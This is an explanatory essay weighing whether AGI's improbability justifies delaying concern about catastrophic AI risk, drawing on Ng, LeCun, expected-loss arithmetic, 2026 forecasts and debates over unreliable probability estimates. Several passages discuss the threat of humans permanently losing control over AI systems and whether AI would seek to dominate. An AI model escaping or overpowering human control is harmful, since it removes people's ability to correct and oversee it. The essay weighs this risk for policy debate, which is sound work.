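# Is the improbability of AGI a reason to delay concern about advanced AI risk?

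## What does the argument for waiting claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Some researchers and company leaders think AGI could cause a catastrophe, which here means irreversible global harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Others reply that AGI is improbable, or at least far off, and that concern about its dangers should wait until evidence justifies it. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have defended versions of this reply for years. Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and won the Turing Award for computer science.

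People who argue about AGI sometimes define it differently. In February 2026, Ng defined it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and put it decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. LeCun rejects the word "general". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he argued that human intelligence is itself specialised, since a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. Someone who requires AGI to do "any task" will call it less probable than someone who requires only "nearly all tasks", even if both expect the same machines on the same dates.

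The dispute is about how to weigh a small chance of a very large harm. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000, the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000.

### The two arguments

The argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. AGI is improbable.
2. Improbable dangers do not merit effort now.
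3. If AGI becomes more probable, evidence of the change will appear.
4. Therefore concern about AGI should wait for that evidence.

People reason this way all the time, and often well. A farmer does not spray for a pest that nobody has found within a thousand miles. This is sensible partly because the pest is unlikely to arrive, but also because neighbouring districts would report it first, spraying takes only a day, and the worst outcome is one lost harvest. If any of those facts were different, the same low probability might justify a different decision.

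The claim that improbable dangers do not merit effort is too strong. House fires are improbable in any given year, but people still buy insurance and smoke detectors. A defensible version would be that a danger does not merit effort when the effort outweighs the expected loss it prevents. Applying that version to AGI requires some estimate of both. The claim that evidence will appear also needs to specify that it will appear early enough to respond, because evidence that arrives a week before the harm is of little use to anyone who needs five years to prepare.

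The opposing argument starts from that last point:

1. Preparation against a catastrophe takes time.
2. The danger may arrive faster than the response to it.
3. Therefore action must begin before the danger is visible.

The argument also has a gap between "may" in the second line and "must" in the third. Someone could use the same three lines to demand preparation for any fast disaster imaginable, including an alien landing. Supporters usually close the gap with a probability estimate. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a forum discussion, one participant reasoned that artificial superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will eventually arrive and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Another participant objected that it could happen in any of many decades, so the starting estimate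 for any one of them should be far below 1%, and only evidence could raise it. The two disagree about what the estimate should be before there is much evidence, and much of the wider dispute stems from the same disagreement.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, takes the uncertainty as a reason to act. He argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that, without good arguments for dismissing the danger, decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that uncertainty about a grave harm does not justify failing to guard against it. This does not settle how much precaution to take.

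A person can consistently believe that AGI is improbable and that preparation has to start before the danger is evident. People who would wait and people who would prepare now disagree about whether there will be a timely warning, meaning evidence that convinces those who must act and comes early enough for their response to work. Those who would wait expect one, while their opponents think convincing evidence may come too late or never.

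### Early statements of the case for waiting

In 2015 a reporter asked Ng about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng answered, in an interview available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He put hostile AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and said he did not know which. He thought human-level AI would need quite different algorithms. His evidence was that the translation software of the day had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

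In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a written answer on Quora, Ng also argued that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", when job losses from automation deserved their attention. He was still using the Mars comparison when he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years. His 2026 figure of "decades" refers to AGI, which need not be sentient or hostile, so it is not a straightforward revision of the earlier one. The shorter timescale still matters in practice, because governments routinely plan pensions and power stations over decades, while plans that look a thousand years ahead, such as those for burying nuclear waste, are rare.

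Ng's comparison contains two separate claims, that the problem is remote and that early work on it would achieve nothing. The second could be true even of a danger that was close and likely. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) noticed that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other events had happened. Overpopulation on Mars also suits his argument unusually well because it would build up over generations, and population counts would give plenty of warning. Ng would need to show that the danger from AI would build up slowly too.

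Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) reports that LeCun, at a press event in Paris in June 2023, compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before the turbojet existed. That October he told the Financial Times that regulating leading-edge AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, and that debate about existential risk was "very premature" until researchers had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In a May 2024 post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he wrote that controlling machines far cleverer than people would not be an urgent problem until researchers had at least "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one that could outthink a house cat.

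LeCun uses the cat comparison to specify what evidence would end the wait, which Ng does not do. His standard is demanding because he asks for a design with particular faculties, and a system could do a great deal of human work without them.

Yann LeCun compared AI safety to turbojet safety in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said engineers made turbojets reliable by refining the designs for decades, without discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. Safety was part of designing a better engine. He expects AI developers to work the same way, adding guardrails and correcting them when the system does something unexpected. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill everyone.

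A jet engine failure can kill everyone aboard one aircraft, but the engine's makers can study the wreckage and alter the next engine. AI developers could learn in the same way if their systems' first serious failures were also local. LeCun gives reasons to expect this. He thinks progress will be gradual, with many developers working at once, so that well-behaved systems will be available to use against any that go wrong. If he is wrong and an early failure is irreversible, developers will have no chance to apply what they learn from it. The decades spent refining jet engines also weaken the case for waiting, because they suggest that making a powerful technology safe is slow work.

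### Three meanings of "improbable"

In June 2023, 119 chief executives at a Yale conference answered a survey about whether AI could destroy humanity. Taylor reports that 34% said it had the potential to do so within ten years, 8% said within five, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". Someone in that majority might have believed that AGI will never come, that it will not come soon, or that it would not be dangerous. Different evidence would overturn each of these beliefs.

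People who believe that AGI will never come think that something permanently prevents it. If they are right, preparation is wasted at any date. LeCun does not share this belief, and said in *Learning Abstractions* that there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in all domains.

He does believe that AGI will not come soon. In the 2024 podcast he gave it "at least a decade and probably much more". Brown University (2026) reported that he regards large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, as essentially a dead end on the path to AGI. If he is right, the danger is delayed but not removed, so how much his view matters for action now depends on how long preparation takes. Ten years is ample time to draft a safety standard but may not be enough to negotiate and enforce a treaty.

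The belief that AGI would not be dangerous does not depend on when AGI arrives. LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that produces the impulse to dominate others. On the podcast he added that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in chimpanzees but not in orangutans, which are also clever. He still rejected extinction fears in May 2026, calling them "extremely destructive" and wrong in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Faster progress towards AGI would not refute his argument. Observations of how capable systems behave when their instructions conflict with their users' interests would be more relevant.

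A decision should depend on p, a probability that combines all three beliefs. It is the probability that AGI arrives within the period considered and would cause catastrophe if nobody had prepared. To calculate p, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that period by the chance that its arrival would cause catastrophe in an unprepared world. Suppose one person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 5% chance of then causing catastrophe if nobody had prepared. For that person, p is 1%. Another person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving in that time but only a 0.1% chance of causing catastrophe, so their p is 0.09%, and they have much less reason to worry despite being more confident that AGI will arrive.

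### Four levels of concern

"Concern" is as vague a word as "improbable". Its least demanding form is watching, which means measuring what AI systems can do, making forecasts, and discussing the danger in public. Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, defended this level of concern in an interview with Fortune (2026). She would say only that "it's not zero" about the odds of human extinction from AI, but thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about the risk. Waiting requires watching, since someone has to be looking to notice new evidence. In the forum thread on Ng, a commenter paraphrases LeCun as saying that people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it.

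Research, such as work on how to control capable systems and test whether they are safe, costs more. Building institutions is more demanding still, because a regulator or an international inspection body needs staff, legal powers and the cooperation of the companies it oversees. Restricting development requires the greatest sacrifice, since it means giving up or delaying the technology's benefits. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for a restriction of this kind, an immediate international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and argues that lesser measures cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

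Ng was explaining why he did no research on the problem, whereas LeCun was objecting to regulation, particularly of research and development. Even the economist Robin Hanson, who argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, does not mind groups with small budgets studying scenarios of proportionally small probability.

A probability too low to justify a ban can still justify research, as a short calculation with invented figures shows. Let p be one in a thousand, and let the loss from catastrophe, L, be $1,000 trillion (putting any price on extinction is contentious, but the example needs one). The expected loss is then $1 trillion. A programme of preparation that costs c and removes a fraction e of the risk is worth its price when

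p × e × L > c.

A research programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk prevents $10 billion of expected loss, ten times its cost. A ban that removes 90% of the risk prevents $900 billion of expected loss, but it isn't worthwhile if it costs the world $5 trillion in lost benefits. With these figures, the research is worthwhile whenever p is above one in 10,000, and the ban only when p is above about one in 180. Between those two values, the danger is too improbable to justify a ban but probable enough to justify the research.

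The calculation treats the choice as now or never. Those who favour waiting have a third option in mind, which is to hold the money back and spend it once a warning comes. How good that option is depends on how likely the warning is to come in time, and this completes the list of quantities on which the dispute turns:

- p, the probability that AGI arrives within the period considered and would cause catastrophe if nobody had prepared. "Never", "not soon" and "not dangerous" are all claims about p.
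- L, the loss from catastrophe. The larger it is, the smaller the probability that can justify a given expense.
- c, the cost of a programme of preparation, including whatever else the money and attention could have achieved. Ng's complaint about misallocated resources belongs here.
- e, the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. If early work really is unproductive, as Ng held, e is close to zero for anything begun today.
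- q, the probability of a timely warning. LeCun's expectation of gradual progress and correctable mistakes amounts to a high estimate of q, and the opposing argument depends on a lower one.

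## How improbable is AGI, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The probability p combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that a catastrophe follows, and forecasters have given more attention to the first. The arrival dates they predict depend heavily on what they count as AGI.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting other events. Asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median respondent said 80%. The median forecast for the year this would happen, if it did, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition of AGI was demanding, since a system had to outperform a professional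 at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The figure is approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century and, if it does arrive, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual estimates for AGI by 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The panel's true median could differ noticeably from 40%, but it is hard to see how it could be low enough to make AGI by 2050 as improbable as a house fire.

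Members of the forecasting website Metaculus expect AGI sooner. In late July 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032. On an older Metaculus question, more than 1,300 forecasters put the chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it was of very little use to policymakers, since a system can pass exams without being able to replace a worker.

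AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, describes a large survey from 2023. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Some delay between invention and use is normal, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had not thought about the two questions together. Different phrasings of a single definition can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The forecasts also changed quickly, with the date for machines outperforming humans moving from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

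Some forecasters prefer a narrower milestone, the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research and development, because AI systems that improve their successors might speed up everything that follows. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, its host Wiblin (2026) called full automation of this work "imaginable" in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He also saw a very real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s.

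These forecasts therefore give little support to the claim that AGI is improbable within the next 25 years, but more to the claim that it is improbable within the next five, particularly if AGI is defined strictly.

### The lowest estimates

Some authors reach much lower figures by breaking the arrival of AGI into steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, lists developments that would all have to occur by 2043, including the invention of the necessary algorithms, a steep fall in running costs, cheap and capable robots, a vast expansion of chip production, and the avoidance of wars or regulations that would derail the work. The paper estimates the chance of each and multiplies them.

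When a forecast multiplies many probabilities, small errors in the same direction compound into a large one. Ten steps with a 60% chance each have a joint chance of 0.6%, compared with 11% at 80% each and 35% at 90% each. A forecaster who slightly underestimates every step will therefore greatly underestimate the joint chance.

The method also gives too low a probability if the list includes a step that AGI could do without. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list includes cheap robots, but a system with no body might do nearly all cognitive work, and might be dangerous, so a low chance of AGI with cheap robots does not by itself make p low. Each additional route to AGI also raises its probability. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied this reasoning to AGI before 2050. He argued that either current methods would succeed quickly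 or researchers would look for better ones and probably find them.

There has been progress on some of the steps since 2023. Wiblin reports an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that as AI systems completed longer software tasks, the cost of using them stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person. The computing power available for AI is tripling every year, but the stock of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. By 2030 the AI industry may be using so large a share of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from phones and games consoles. Wiblin expects progress to slow then if AGI has not arrived.

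A different kind of low estimate rests on the limits of today's technology. In October 2025 one sceptic put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, arguing that language models mostly memorised, had done little for productivity, failed at "agentic" tasks (in which a system acts by itself over many steps), and had produced no original science. The sceptic also argued that AGI would need a new approach, and that seven years was too short to turn one from an idea into a finished system.

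Several of these premises became less plausible within months. In December 2025 programmers began handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. By May 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, which would be surprising if its product were of little use. The same month OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, about how often pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. As for the seven years, OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, when few people expected its successors to pass graduate exams by 2025. That progress is a reason not to put the chance of reaching AGI in seven years below one in a thousand, though it doesn't prove that seven years would be enough.

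The premise that has held up best is that AI systems do badly at messy work, where goals are vague and feedback is slow. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no means of cooking them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a test that imitates a month of work in fields such as product management, the best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time. These results matter a great deal under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody has found a good way to measure whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones.

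The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors make the more radical claim that human-like AI is computationally intractable. They argue that the computation needed to learn human-like behaviour from data grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could complete it. If they are right, larger data centres will not help. A new model's good test results would not refute such a theorem, but the theorem's relevance to p is less clear. Intractability results usually concern the hardest cases of a general problem, while engineers need a system that works well enough on the cases that come up. A system could also do most human work, or a great deal of harm, without behaving much like a human.

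Low estimates of catastrophe also raise the question of how to average over uncertainty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He argues that "means are misleading" when several uncertain probabilities are multiplied and each could be wrong by orders of magnitude, because a few pessimistic combinations can dominate the average. He thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

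Even if his point about the typical case is correct, it may not settle what to do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The most likely risk is 1%, but the average is 5.9%. Someone deciding without knowing which is true should use the average, because expected loss counts the bad case in proportion to its probability.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

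An argument that gives a very small probability may itself be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the event in question and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, which is the figure the argument's author reports. P(X|not A) is the probability a reasonable person would assign to the event after learning that the argument is unsound.

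Suppose an argument like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's gives AGI a 0.4% chance. A reader thinks the argument 90% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the chance at 20%. The calculation is

0.4% × 0.9 + 20% × 0.1 = 0.36% + 2% = 2.36%.

The result is about six times the argument's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. The total stays below 0.5% only if the reader is more than 99% sure that the argument is sound, and few arguments about the future of a technology deserve that much confidence.

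The formula also lowers very high estimates, so anyone who uses it against confident sceptics has to accept its use against confident believers too. If an argument implies a 95% chance of AGI, and a reader thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the chance at 20%, the combined estimate is 80%.

How much the correction matters depends on the decision. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, research was worthwhile if p was above one in 10,000, and a ban only if p was above about one in 180. Suppose AGI would have a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if nobody had prepared. Then p is one in 5,000 if the chance of AGI is 0.4%, about one in 850 if it is the corrected 2.36%, and one in 50 if it is the expert panel's rough 40%. Research is worthwhile on all three estimates, but a ban is worthwhile only on the panel's.

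The formula's weak point is that somebody has to supply the 90% and the 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to a similar remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that forecasters should allow for errors in their own assessments. They reply that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess. That seems right, but a forecaster who leaves out the correction is in effect guessing that the chance of error is zero.

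### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, whatever their size. They argue that a forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, reasoning from a trusted theory, or appealing to personal judgement, but that none of these methods is good enough for this risk.

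Car insurers base their estimates on records of thousands of similar drivers, so those estimates may vary by only 20% or so depending on the data they choose. There is no such record for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

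Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids more reliably, even though no human has seen a catastrophic impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Researchers have estimated how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that AGI would need about as much, but those assumptions are far less certain than the physics of asteroids and do not address whether people could control AGI.

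The remaining estimates rest on personal judgement, and they disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

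Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why a good track record, which would normally show whom to trust, does not help with estimates of very unlikely events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Their forecasts differ only on events so rare that the difference hardly affects their scores. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, so a forecaster could exaggerate small risks ten-thousandfold for a whole career without anyone being able to show it.

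They also argue from legitimacy, saying that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they can examine, and that a number nobody can explain is not such a reason. They still favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible, but they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

This is a strong argument against precise estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but a weaker one against forecasts of AGI's arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because milestones are reached often enough to show who forecasts them well. They object to AGI as a milestone because there is no agreement on what would count as AGI.

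They have more trouble explaining why unreliable numbers should favour one side. They discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but set aside reasons why forecasters might understate it, on the ground that whoever proposes a restriction carries the burden of proof. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also suggested that a policy which must be helpful if the risk is negligible should also be helpful if the risk is high. A government that waits is also relying on an estimate, because it is acting as if p × e × L were smaller than c.

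Another reader raised a difficulty with the definition of p. Astronomers can say what an asteroid would do if nobody tried to deflect it, but it is hard to imagine AI development in which "nobody had prepared", because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A less drastic answer is to assume that companies will do some safety work for commercial reasons, and to count only additional work as preparation. This makes p smaller than it would be if developers were wholly careless, and people who disagree about how careful companies are will disagree about p.

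Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts without relying on their exact values, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11, 2001, without first agreeing on how likely either is. Planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle without preparation. They still need a rough probability to rule out implausible scenarios, such as an alien landing. But they need only enough precision to separate one in ten from one in a billion, and the disputed estimates of AGI may be good enough for that.

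### From "uncertain" to "safe"

Some people argue that because nobody can predict what AI will do, there is no need to worry. The blogger Scott Alexander named this inference in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had pointed out that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

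Alexander tried to find a version of the argument that works. Perhaps Cowen meant that very few things have come close to killing humanity, so anyone who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence. But the estimated risk depends on the comparison chosen. None of the perhaps hundred major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. On Alexander's count, however, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Both counts are rough, and natural selection is a poor model for a product that people design. He thinks that choosing between such comparisons requires the same arguments about AI that the comparison was supposed to replace.

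Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes. Alexander responds by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be traders, scientists, missionaries or long dead, and anyone could extend the list to a hundred possibilities, only one of which is "the aliens kill everybody". But that wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the length of the list depends on how finely its author divides the harmless outcomes, and the possibilities need not be equally likely.

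Alexander compares treating an unproven danger as zero risk to the reasoning of some doctors in the early weeks of Covid-19, who saw no need to guard against the virus spreading between people because there was no evidence that it did. Nobody had yet done the studies, so the lack of evidence showed very little.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance is less convincing. He writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who applied this to "AGI will first arrive in the 2030s", and then to the 2040s and the 2050s, would assign a total of 150% to three outcomes, at most one of which can happen. To turn ignorance into a probability, someone must first decide which possibilities to compare, and the forum participants in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* disagreed about that. Alexander's own estimate for extinction was 33%, which he based on having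 thought about the question for a long time.

Anyone who treats uncertainty as reassurance commits the fallacy. The charge does not apply in the same way to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that the risk is unknown and recommend policies that do not depend on its size. Exposing the fallacy also does not show that AI is dangerous, because uncertainty is not evidence of disaster either.

### How past forecasts have fared

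The best-documented forecast of AGI is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the computation available to AI developers would grow and when it would be enough. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

Alexander reviewed the report in 2026 and found that she had predicted the boom in data centres rather well. Her large mistake was about algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets from each unit of computation. She expected their efficiency to improve by roughly 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a fairly easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and she wrote at the time that she had given this part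 of the model the least attention.

Errors in growth rates compound. Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson had effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) growing about 3.6-fold a year. Data from the research organisation Epoch AI showed 10.7-fold growth. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies effective computation by about 600 and the faster one by about 140,000. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

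Alexander describes the original forecast as twenty years too late, but this assumes that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s, which nobody yet knows. So far, events have tested the model's inputs but not its predicted date. The report is still a good example of the failure that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described. It gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that mid-range forecasts made in 2026 now predict, partly because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers.

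Other forecasters have expected change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, according to Wiblin, Anthropic put the share of its own merged code written by AI at 80%, and Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. Both men foresaw a real change but underestimated how long it would take to spread through ordinary work.

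People who made detailed predictions at the start of 2025 did better. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes a study of forecasters who were fairly bullish about AI. On average, they were about right on how models would score in tests of ability, but they expected the leading AI companies' annual revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. Predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting thirty, so their success is weak evidence about whether anyone's date for AGI is right.

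Opinion about AGI has changed more than the technology has. Early in 2025, many people became convinced that AGI was near because of new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Metaculus forecasters then expected AGI in July 2031, but by January 2026 they had moved the date to November 2033. Training on mathematics and code had improved models less broadly than developers had hoped, and a model that had improved greatly at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight. Analysts also calculated that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every answer.

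Opinion was already shifting back toward an earlier arrival of AGI. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said they needed another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin, who had recorded an explanation of the lengthening forecasts just as they began to shorten, judged in July that the year's evidence pointed to AGI arriving about one year sooner. By then, Metaculus forecasters had also moved their date about a year earlier. Meanwhile, AI ability had risen fairly steadily on an index that Epoch AI compiles from about 40 tests. 80,000 Hours suspected that both swings in opinion had gone too far.

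The expert panel's views have also shifted, though less sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI would prove to be. Among experts who answered in both the first and latest rounds, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

In 2026 it became harder to measure how capable the best AI systems were, and this matters more to the case for waiting than any of these dates. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with 50% reliability. That length had been doubling about every four months. By the summer the best systems had reached the top of METR's scale, somewhere between 12 and 24 hours, and METR had no standard tasks hard enough to measure them properly. In March, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government,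 had written in a personal capacity that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and that forecasters were now "flying blind".

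## How small must a risk be before it can be ignored?

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom. Szilard suspected that the split, called fission, released neutrons that could split more atoms, and that such a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside Germany to keep this secret, and asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to pass the request on to Enrico Fermi.

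Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940* recounts that Fermi dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction with "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission would release neutrons and make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him the same chance of dying.

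Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking every precaution. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and set up an experiment with a colleague, Walter Zinn. On 3 March they saw the neutrons after one afternoon's work.

People still tell this story because the remote possibility came true. If forecasters who say "ten per cent" are any good, there should be about nine forgotten stories, in which the possibility didn't come true, for each one like it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange in the debate about AI but declines to draw a lesson about every remote possibility. Rabi's narrower point was that nobody can call a probability negligible without knowing what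 is at stake. He would presumably have worried less about odds of one in ten million, and his remark gives no way of finding where between ten per cent and that figure a sensible person stops worrying.

### A worked case

The formula from the first section, p × e × L > c, gives one way to find that point. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AGI arrives in the period considered, and a 10% chance that it would then cause catastrophe if nobody had prepared. Then p is 0.1%. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk (e = 0.1) lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000.

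For L, the loss, American government agencies have a standard method, which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe. Economists ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or observe how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That is roughly the "value of a statistical life" that agencies use. For 340 million Americans, L comes to $3.4 quadrillion, and the benefit of the programme is

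0.001 × 0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion = $340 billion.

If the programme costs $10 billion, it is worth 34 times its price. If p is a hundred times smaller, the benefit falls to $3.4 billion and the programme costs more than it is worth. It breaks even when p is about one in 34,000. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI is still 10%, this means a chance of AGI of about one in 3,400, or 0.03%.

The programme changes each person's risk by one in 10,000, which is about the size of change that economists study when they estimate the value of a life, and the benefit comes to $1,000 per American. The $3.4 quadrillion value placed on extinction looks like the most doubtful number here, because it is about 110 times what the United States produces in a year and nobody could ever pay it, but the calculation doesn't require anyone to.

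A more serious doubt is that the method treats a catastrophe as 340 million separate deaths. When one person dies on the road, their family and country carry on, but extinction would end those too and prevent future generations from being born. The method leaves out those future people and the roughly eight billion living outside the United States. It also gives no monetary value to avoiding a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. These omissions mostly make L too small.

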